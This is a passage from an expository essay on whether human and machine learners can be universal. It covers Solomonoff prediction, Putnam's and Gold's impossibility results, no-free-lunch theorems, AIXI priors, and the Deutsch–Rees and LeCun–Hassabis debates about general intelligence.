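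Hall's defenders can reply that a gradual increase may cross a threshold, after which further increases add no new abilities. For example, mathematicians have proved that no Turing machine with only two states and two symbols is universal, but Minsky's machine with seven states and four symbols is. Given enough tape, Minsky's machine can compute anything that a machine with a thousand states can, though it may take longer.

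Cantlon and Piantadosi cite two results about memory that seem to conflict. The first is that a machine can recognise only the patterns a fixed-memory machine can if its working memory grows more slowly than log log *n* as its input of *n* symbols gets longer. This is the kind of threshold Hall needs. For an input of 65,536 symbols, log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n* is only 4. The second, the space hierarchy theorem, is that machines with sufficiently more memory can always solve further problems, so there is no last threshold.

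The theorem applies to machines with a limit on how much memory they can use for an input of a given length. A universal machine that can get more tape whenever it runs out can solve all of those problems. The important question for learners is therefore whether they can keep extending their own memory. People do this by writing, naming patterns and drawing diagrams. Chimpanzees benefited from tokens for "same" and "different", but researchers had to supply the tokens.

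If human ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to make such aids for themselves, a being with a larger memory might learn faster than we do but still be unable to learn any subject that we could not. The comparison with computers suggests this is possible but does not prove it, because universal computation does not guarantee universal learning. If such a being could learn a rule that people could not learn with any notation or amount of teaching, that would show that human learning also has a ceiling.

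## What mathematics says about a learner that can learn everything

Experiments alone cannot prove that an ape has a fixed ceiling, because nobody can give it unlimited time. But mathematicians can reason about learners with unlimited time, memory and data, and ask what they would still fail to learn. The usual task is to predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. This includes predicting words, pictures and measurements, since people can encode them as 0s and 1s.

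Hall cites the ideal predictor that Solomonoff described in 1964 as mathematical evidence for the universality hypothesis. This predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, however long the sequence continues, but every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor uses a universal machine and the digits seen so far, called *x*. It works as follows:

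1. Run every possible program on the machine. Each program is itself a string of 0s and 1s, and no program is the beginning of another.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with *x*.
3. Give each of these a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin once for each bit.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, and separately of those that print 1 next. The probabilities of 0 and 1 are in proportion to these sums.

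In the notation of *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), slightly simplified, the total weight of the programs that reproduce *x* is

P(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

where |*p*| is the length of *p*. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then P(*x*1) ÷ (P(*x*0) + P(*x*1)), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only two programs reproduce them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent, to the next digit being 0. If a 0 comes next, the second program no longer fits the data. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the long ones carry little weight.

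The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, or K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A very short program can print the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain more or less the whole number.

K limits how many mistakes the predictor can make. Take the probabilities that it gave to the digits that actually came, and multiply them together. This product never falls below 2<sup>−K</sup>, because the shortest program for the sequence always fits the data and always contributes that weight. Each time the predictor gives the true digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. A similar calculation limits the total error:

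total probability given to wrong digits ≤ K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K

If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

The bound does not fix when the mistakes happen. A short program can print a billion 0s and then start alternating between 1s and 0s, and the predictor will be almost certain of another 0 when the first 1 arrives. There is also no general way to work out how many mistakes are left, because no program can compute K for every sequence.

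Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, K for the true probabilities limits the total mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. So if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the predicted probability of heads will approach 70 percent.

These guarantees assume that a program, perhaps with some coin tosses, could have generated the data. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that it is hard to judge whether this is always true of nature. A related predictor, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computable predictors, has a guarantee for every sequence. Suppose a predictor's loss is measured in bits, with one bit for giving the true digit a probability of one half. If one of the computable predictors starts with a weight of 1/1,024,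 the average's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 10 bits. But no program can compute this average either.

### A sequence that always does the opposite

A computer can approximate Solomonoff's sums by running more programs for longer. As it finds programs that reproduce the data, each sum rises towards its true value. But a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print the right digit at the next step, or may never print anything again. The prediction depends on the ratio of two such sums, so it can rise or fall as the computer runs, and there is no way to tell how close it is to its final value.

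This explains the difficulty but does not rule out a shortcut. The philosopher Hilary Putnam ruled one out in an argument published in 1963, which criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write formal rules for learning from evidence. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, a universal predictor should eventually detect every computable pattern, and a program should be able to compute its predictions. Putnam showed that no predictor can meet both conditions.

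Consider a predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Someone who knows this rule can build a sequence by always writing the digit that the predictor did not guess:

| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every digit of this trivial pattern wrong.

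Another predictor might guess 1 first and then always the opposite of the last digit. It gets 101010… entirely right, but the sequence that defeats it is 000000…, on which the majority predictor is always right. A third predictor could combine the two by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and the majority predictor when they are level. The sequence that defeats it is 11000111000111…, which continues in runs of three.

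The same recipe works against any computable predictor. At each step, it runs the predictor on the digits so far and writes the digit the predictor did not guess. If the predictor gives probabilities, the recipe writes the less likely digit, so the predictor never does better than a coin toss. The recipe is a program, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns it. Since Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, no program can compute that predictor. Hall knew this, and describes the construction as forcing the machine to try to outwit itself.

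More powerful machines would have the same problem. Suppose a predictor had an oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will finish. It could then compute Solomonoff's predictions and so learn every sequence that an ordinary program can print. But the recipe, run with the same oracle, would produce a new sequence that the predictor could not learn. Sterkenburg notes that this recurs with oracles at every higher level.

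### Gold's theorem and the use of a clock

Gold, whose simple learner works through a numbered list of rules, wanted a learner to do more than predict correctly. It must also name a program for the hidden rule, and it must settle on a correct one after finitely many changes. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for every computable function, even if it eventually sees every input with its output. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) explains that his proof forces any learner to keep changing its guess forever.

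One way to do this is to show the learner 0s until the program it names predicts another 0, then show it a 1, and repeat. If the learner at some point stops predicting 0s for good, the rest of the sequence is all 0s, so it fails on a simple sequence. Otherwise each 1 refutes the learner's latest program, and the learner never settles. A program can carry out this process, so the resulting sequence is computable.

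Gold's better-known theorem from the same year is about languages. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* describes its setting, in which the learner sees only sentences from the language and is never told which strings are not in it. Gold showed that no learner can learn every language from such data if the class of possible languages contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

Papazov and Flammarion show that, with a little more information, one algorithm can overcome the barrier and learn every function that a Turing machine can compute. Along with each input and output, the learner sees a rough upper limit on how many steps the computation took. A robot could get this limit by typing a question into a terminal and timing the answer. The limit helps because the learner can reject a candidate program that takes too long, instead of waiting for an answer that may never come.

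The learner doesn't need a clock if it knows in advance how quickly computing time may grow with input size. This covers practically everything real computers do. In both cases the method is far too slow to use, because it searches through all programs in order of size. Still, the results show that Gold's limit depends on what the learner sees. Papazov and Flammarion point out that students rarely learn from answers alone, since they can also watch a teacher work through a problem.

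### Simple predictors have simple blind spots

For every computable predictor, Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that the predictor fails to predict, though this might hardly matter if the sequence were strange enough. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, examined how complex such a sequence has to be. A program can print the sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

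A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. If it were much simpler, its opposing sequence would have a complexity below *n*, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence that it always gets wrong.

Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum. It stores the exact number of programs of up to *n* bits that print digits forever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then uses one that agrees with the data to make its predictions. Storing the number takes about *n* bits. No general method can calculate the number for every *n*, and the predictor cannot learn it by watching the sequence.

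This doesn't rule out Turing's hope that a child's mind contains rather little mechanism, because a simple predictor can still learn many complex sequences. One that always guesses 0, for example, learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated the beginning. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. The 100th digit could take 10<sup>30</sup> steps, so any sequence this predictor can't learn is practically impossible to compute.

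That is reassuring only for a learner with unlimited time, because this short predictor is impossibly slow. If a predictor answers in a millisecond, its opposing sequence takes only about a millisecond per digit to compute. Real predictors can therefore have blind spots that are easy to compute, as the majority predictor does.

Predictors exist for every level of complexity, but Legg's final theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms has a level beyond which it cannot prove that any particular predictor succeeds. Legg puts that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms. Someone could build a predictor that succeeds beyond that level and never be able to prove how capable it was.

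### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, compare learners across all possible worlds. LeCun and Hassabis have drawn on such theorems to argue about whether brains are general. In the version for prediction, a world is a sequence of *n* binary digits, and a learner is any rule that guesses each digit from the earlier ones. The theorem is that if all 2<sup>*n*</sup> sequences are equally likely, every learner has an expected error rate of exactly one half.

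Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with three days of breakfast oatmeal, which may or may not be tasty. With three digits instead of three breakfasts, the majority predictor and the one that guesses the opposite of the last digit make these numbers of mistakes:

| Sequence | Majority predictor | Opposite-of-last predictor |
|---|---|---|
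| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 2 |

Each predictor makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The same is true of all 128 possible predictors for three digits, because at every point the sequence can continue in two ways and any guess matches exactly one of them.

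Wolpert's original theorem gives the same result for learners that study some labelled cases and then sort unseen ones into two classes. Wolpert concluded that choosing the method that did best in past tests has no more formal justification than choosing the one that did worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats two scientists as learning algorithms and finds no reason in advance to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

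The usual reply is that the theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no structure. Suppose a learner has seen twenty 0s in a row. As many sequences continue with a 1 as with a 0, so if all sequences are equally likely, the twenty 0s don't help it predict the next digit. Giving every sequence the same weight therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. For infinite sequences, it also means assuming that, with probability 1, no program could print the sequence, whereas Solomonoff's predictor is designed for sequences that a program could have generated.

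Wolpert answers that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights and hasn't. They are right that the theorem gives no reason to think all learners are equally good in our world. They keep a weaker conclusion, which needs no averaging. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. The sequence 101010… is such a situation for the majority predictor. In this form, the no-free-lunch theorem adds little to what Putnam had already shown.

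### From bias to a ceiling

Hall reports an argument from inductive bias that goes further and concludes that no usable learner can be universal. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can learn. It also makes the learner more likely to get stuck on an answer that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

But a bias can be strong without imposing much of a ceiling. Solomonoff's predictor strongly favours short programs. It gives a 1,000-bit program 2<sup>900</sup> times less weight than a 100-bit one, yet the limit on its mistakes is only ten times as high when the longer program generates the sequence. The bias delays learning but does not make any computable sequence impossible to learn. The algorithms that Papazov and Flammarion describe also try simple programs first and move on when those fail, and a computer can run them. But they are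 far too slow to use, so they do not refute the claim that usable learners are limited.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard methods need two inputs, the data and a model, which is the set of hypotheses the user wants to consider, so these methods have no fixed bias of their own. A person can give the same method straight lines for one problem and curves for another. Someone still has to choose the model, and a program that chose it from the data alone would have its own blind spot. But the user can switch models, and Hall adds that a scientific community can search among biases.

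### Learners that choose what they see

A predictor's guesses don't change the digits it sees, but a learner that acts can affect what it sees, so it may never come across the evidence it needs. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff's predictor to choosing actions. It starts with a prior that gives every computable environment some probability, and it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

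For prediction, changing the universal machine alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant, however long the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI following almost any routine a program can carry out.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that AIXI is 99 percent sure that leaving its routine would bring a reward of 0 forever. Even if the other 1 percent of the probability is on the highest possible reward, the expected reward for leaving is at most 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the routine as long as it expects the routine to bring more than that. Its belief is only about what would happen if it left, so nothing it observes while following the routine counts against that belief. Yet this prior, like other universal priors, gives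 some probability to every computable environment.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, but its routine gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. They also show that AIXI, which gets the highest score on one measure of intelligence when it has a matching prior, can come close to the lowest possible score with a different prior. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the chosen prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting.

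Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

This dogmatic prior does not impose a fixed ceiling. If someone pushed AIXI off its routine once and a reward followed, that would immediately refute the belief. But more time alone would not help. People who are sure they cannot do mathematics, and so never try, may be in a similar position.

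### Ever better approximations

Because computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictor better and better, Hall concludes that no impossibility theorem could stop learners at any fixed level.

Such approximations exist. A computer can run all programs of up to 20 bits for a million steps each, and then raise both limits. There are only about two million strings of up to 20 bits, but about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> of up to 100 bits. A computer that tried three billion strings per second would need 27 trillion years to try them all.

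Putnam's recipe also works against all these approximations, because a computer can run them. As Sterkenburg points out, none of them can learn every computable sequence, the ability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg adds that calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff's means little, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of universal machine and limits.

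Hall is still right that these theorems set no level that all programs must stay below. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Gordon Belot showing that, for several kinds of prediction, no computable predictor is best. For each one, another computable predictor succeeds in all the same cases and in some others.

However, an endless series of better predictors becomes a single learner only if something moves from each one to the next. If a program does this by doubling its limits every day, the program and all its future improvements form one computable predictor. Putnam's recipe can simulate the improvements and produce a sequence that contradicts every guess. The same applies to a program that rewrites its own code, as long as it works only from the digits and its own calculations. Either program could keep learning new sequences forever without learning that sequence, just as someone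 could list even numbers forever without reaching 7.

A learner can learn more with information from outside the sequence. If someone kept adding rules to the list used by Gold's learner, and every program that prints digits forever eventually got onto the list, the learner would learn every computable sequence. But no program could supply all these rules, because the supplier and the learner together would be a single program with a blind spot of its own. A teacher that is a program can remove any one blind spot by stating the rule to a learner that can use it, but it cannot remove all of them.

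If human brains work by computable processes, the same reasoning applies to people. For each person, there would be a computable sequence on which every guess they made was wrong. To build it, someone would need a working copy of the person, updated with everything the person saw and heard. The theorems would then rule out a person who can learn every computable sequence from its digits alone, just as they rule out such a machine.

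These theorems don't refute Hall's weaker claim that humans can learn whatever any other universal learner can. That claim depends partly on whether one learner can use an answer that another gives it. The majority predictor will keep getting 101010… wrong forever because its program can't accept hints. A person who kept guessing wrongly could be told that the digits alternate, and would then make no more mistakes. For a more complicated sequence, telling the person the rule would help only if they could follow it.

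## Whether a brain is general because it can run any program

A person who can follow a short rule can also follow a very long one, given enough paper and patience. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch draws on this kind of universality to argue that people are universal explainers, who can explain whatever any other being can. His argument concerns both the brain's hardware, meaning the physical machine, and its software, meaning the ideas and ways of thinking it runs.

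### Brains as hardware

Deutsch told Patel that brains are computationally universal, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run. Those limits can be severe. For some long lists of cities, nobody could work out the shortest route through all of them within the age of the universe. But people can add speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Better hardware alone therefore could not keep an AI or an alien as far above us as we are above ants.

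Some minds might instead have a special part that others lack. Deutsch imagines a person born without the piece of brain that produces love, or mathematical insight, and argues as follows:

1. The missing piece would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals.
2. A computer could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust.
3. A device that did this would have the same effect as the missing piece, so the person could then love or have mathematical insight.

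The second step assumes that a computer can simulate any part of a brain. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he had proved Turing's conjecture holds in physics if quantum theory is true. This means roughly that one universal computer can simulate any physical object. It might have to be a quantum computer, though an ordinary one could compute the same things more slowly. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that human mathematical insight depends on physics that no computer can simulate, though nobody has found such physics.

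Even if every step is right, the argument applies to apes as well as humans, as Deutsch accepts. A chimpanzee's brain has the same kinds of cell as ours, and the same device could supply whatever it lacks. But the device adds a program that the brain did not have, as well as any speed or memory, so without the device the person or the ape might have a fixed ceiling.

There is better evidence that humans are special in what they can do without surgery. A person with enough paper can run any program by following the table of a universal Turing machine, and no other animal is known to do this. Whether the person can also write the program or understand what it does depends on the brain's software.

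### One kind of explaining

Deutsch argues that people form theories by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation, and then criticising and testing the guess, rather than by extracting theories from observations. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to change while still accounting for what it explains. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different reason for leaving would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can replace the tilt and still explain why Australia has summer while Europe has winter.

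Deutsch thinks this way of making explanations can reach any idea, whereas evolution works by small changes, and the organism has to survive each one. Wings could evolve only from something like a limb. No species could evolve a defence against asteroids, because large ones arrive millions of years apart and put no steady pressure on its genes. An engineer can propose a completely different tail for an aeroplane in one sentence, or think of paper wings on the way to work and reject them without building anything. When Naval asked whether this came from being universal, Deutsch agreed, and said that being universal means we "can get to any idea" and criticise it.

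If there is only one way of making explanations, and people have it, then other minds can at most use it faster or with more memory. Deutsch supports this with a pattern he calls the jump to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits are enough to write every whole number if each digit's value depends on its place. No later system could represent more whole numbers. He thinks that the ability to explain made a similar jump and that there is therefore no level above ours.

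The comparison is suggestive, but a system can also gain some generality without becoming universal. Suppose a machine's only memory is a pile of plates, and it can see, add or remove only the top one. It can check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets by adding a plate for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. With enough plates, it can do this for rows of any length. But it cannot check whether a row of As, a row of Bs and a row of Cs are all equally long, because matching the Bs to the As removes the plates it needs for the Cs. More plates would not solve this, but a second pile would, and it would also make the machine computationally universal.

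Nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove whether or where it stops. Human explanation might be like the machine with two piles, which no further pile could improve, or like the machine with one, which a second pile would improve. Deutsch does not claim to have a proof. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a theory of it, and that questions like this depend on argument.

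### Rees's chimpanzee

Rees wrote that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, and that there may likewise be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". Deutsch described a version of this argument to Patel in which aliens understand something beyond quantum mechanics, their brains are suited to concepts that ours cannot hold, and no extra hardware would give us those concepts.

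Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, people can add to it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it means something that no such aid could supply, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which he considers no better than believing in magic. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he pictures the part of the world that people can explain as a bubble. People inside it could explain the outside no better than by saying that Zeus rules there. If things outside also affect things inside, people cannot really explain the inside either.

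The reply about speed and memory is good, but the charge of magic misses Rees's point. In Rees's example, the aliens have an explanation, so the world is explicable, though not by us. A chimpanzee lives in a world that quantum theory explains, and that world is not magical just because no chimpanzee knows the theory. To rule out the aliens, Deutsch needs to show that every mind that can explain things at all can understand any explanation that another mind can, which is the claim he set out to defend.

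Rees's comparison also has a weakness. If chimpanzees create no explanations at all, as Deutsch believes, humans have an ability that chimpanzees lack entirely, and that difference gives no reason to expect another such step above us. The comparison would be stronger if chimpanzees could explain simple things but not harder ones.

The science journalist John Horgan sided with Rees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He argued that humans evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that most physicists can't make sense of quantum mechanics. His argument makes a human ceiling plausible but doesn't show that there is one, because what something was made for need not limit what it can do. For example, the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables, but its first big job was a calculation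 for the hydrogen bomb.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The same issue came up between two leading AI researchers in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion".

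LeCun's example was chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead by two moves for each side means considering about 35<sup>4</sup>, or 1.5 million, sequences. He said that people are terrible at chess because they search these sequences too slowly and can't remember enough of them.

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined universal intelligence in 2007 as a learner's total score across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Hassabis's claim was about what a system could learn, not how well it already does everything. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it meets, but wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory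 and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Elon Musk posted in support of Hassabis.

Hassabis found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, but he has limited memory and limited time for each move.

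### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They discuss two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They say that both reasons define "general" by what humans do, so it is unsurprising that humans count as general.

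Goldfeder and colleagues accept that Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. If there is a peak to how well humans can adapt to chess, he has reached it. Yet ordinary chess programs play far better and are no longer particularly difficult to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that playing much better is something humans "are incapable of".

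The example shows that humans play badly compared with machines under time limits, but not that they would still play badly with unlimited time. In 1952, Turing worked through his own chess program on paper, taking about half an hour for each move, and lost the game. A person could carry out a modern program in the same way, but their speed would limit them. If the program examines 10 million positions before a move, and the person needs a minute for each, one move would take 19 years without sleep.

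Hassabis's answer about inventing chess bears on a different question, which is how wide a range of things human minds can do. Inventing a game doesn't require playing it well, and the reverse is also true. The invention is evidence of a wide range, because nothing in the lives of hunter-gatherers called for chess. But a wide range can still have limits, and even a long list of successes does not show that there is nothing humans can't do.

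Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which bats do much better than people. People can still learn some of it, though nobody expects them to match bats. In 2021, Liam Norman and colleagues reported training 12 blind and 14 sighted people for ten weeks to sense their surroundings from the echoes of mouth clicks, and both groups improved.

They reply to Hassabis that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant because real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. Counting possible tasks confirms this. A task that turns the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no can be written as a table with 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows, one for each set of answers. Each row can end in yes or no, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible tasks of this kind. With three questions, there are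 8 rows and 256 tasks.

Zheng and Meister's upper bound for a brain's storage is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. With 49 questions, a table has about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> rows, so there are more tasks than the brain has possible states. A machine with 200,000 times as much memory would also have fewer states than there are tasks once there were 67 questions. Almost all of these tasks are random tables with no rule behind them, and nobody could master one without seeing nearly every row. The count therefore shows that all finite learners are specialised, but it gives no reason to think that another learner could find rules that humans can't.

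Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This rules out a system that is good at everything at once, but not one that learns tasks as they arise, because it never has to divide its energy among all of them.

They propose a different goal for AI research, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, so two systems that can learn the same range of tasks could score very differently. They expect specialized systems to do best, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. But a system that met their definition would still be able to learn a very wide range of tasks.

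### Running a program and learning it

Hassabis moves from what a Turing machine can run to what a brain can learn. But a program can be possible to run and still not be learnable, as with Turing's Manchester program. SHA-256, which Bitcoin depends on, is a public procedure for turning a message into 256 binary digits. In 2014, the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of it with pencil and paper in under 17 minutes. He estimated that the 128 rounds for a block of Bitcoin transactions would take about a day and a half.

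Shirriff could do this because the designers had published the rules. Someone who saw only messages and results could infer very little about those rules, since changing one letter of a message changes about half of the digits in the result. A learner that tried every possible program, shortest first, would eventually find the rules, but the search would take longer than the sun will last. So people can run SHA-256 in days but could learn it from examples only in theory.

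Other programs cannot be learned from examples, even in theory. For any computable learner, Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence that the learner always predicts wrongly, though the learner could still run the program for that sequence if someone supplied it. Hassabis's claim, taken literally, is therefore false if "data" means only examples. It is much more plausible if data can include instructions, but then someone else must have found those instructions.

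AI models show the same gap between being able to run any program and learning well. In 2023, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected a Google language model, Flan-U-PaLM, to an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. With enough memory, the combination could run any program. Hassabis is right that such models can be computationally universal. But Flan-U-PaLM was far weaker than the models of 2026, and Schuurmans's result did not make it any better at learning mathematics. If two systems can both run any program and still differ so much in what they learn, this universality cannot explain how well either learns.

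Distinguishing between running a program and learning one resolves much of the dispute. Hassabis and Deutsch are right that people with paper can carry out any computation, so playing chess slowly is not evidence of a fixed ceiling. But as LeCun argues, correctly, this ability doesn't make people good at most tasks, or able to learn them in the time they have. Neither side has shown whether humans could learn everything some other learner can.

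### Running a program and understanding it

Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so it also assumes that a brain able to run a program can come to understand it. Deutsch himself gives a good reason to doubt this. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines that aliens give us an oracle, a machine that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. The oracle could predict that a spaceship would explode on take-off, but scientists would still have to explain why and work out how to design a better one.

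Suppose that Rees's aliens gave us a program for their physics instead. People could run it with pencil and paper, but they would be in the same position as the owners of the oracle. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers are perfect, but the person does not understand a word. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the person would still have to learn Chinese to join the conversation.

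The same doubt applies to extra hardware. A person can get answers from a calculator without knowing how it produces them. An implant that exchanged signals with the rest of the brain might be different, because its results would become part of the person's own thinking. Deutsch's argument that technology could bring people level with any other mind depends on implants of that kind.

Running a program can lead to understanding, though. Suppose you follow a rule of starting at 0 and adding 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 100. Following the rule takes a hundred additions and gives 5,050. Someone who notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99, gets the same total, but can also explain it and can find the total up to a million almost at once. A person might notice the pairs without help after adding for an hour, and a teacher could point them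 out in a minute.

Many programs have no such shortcut. The only way to find out what they do is to run them, so no alien could explain them any better than we could. Rees is right only if some program has a shortcut that the aliens can see but no human could grasp, however long they studied and whatever intermediate steps the aliens taught them. Deutsch has not proved that no such shortcut exists, and Rees has not given an example. A chimpanzee would presumably never grasp the pairs in the sum, but it also cannot follow the rule for the sum. People can follow the rules for any program, so they can at least produce as many examples to study as they like.

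### Deutsch's test for AI

If Deutsch is right, an AGI would have the same range as a human being, and would also be a person. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that he saw no sign of it coming soon. He also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program an AI is the opposite of an AGI. This fits his argument that every laptop already has universal hardware, so the missing part must be a program that creates explanations. He does not think that improving today's programs will produce one.

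Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman was on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025 when his host surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by video from Oxford. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so, what problems it was thinking about and why it chose to work on them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

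The story matters to Deutsch as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not just turning them into actions as a model turns prompts into output. A language model can write a plausible account of a choice it never made, so testers would have to compare the account with a record of what the model had done. Deutsch was still concerned with what such models lack on 30 July 2026, when he led a discussion titled "Limitations of the LLM [large language model] Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

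Four months later, an AI model helped write a paper on the problem Altman had named. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) on 25 November, after working on it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the work took about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The paper proposes a quantum theory of empty space under gravity, and claims to recover a known formula for the entropy of black holes and, as an approximation, Einstein's equations.

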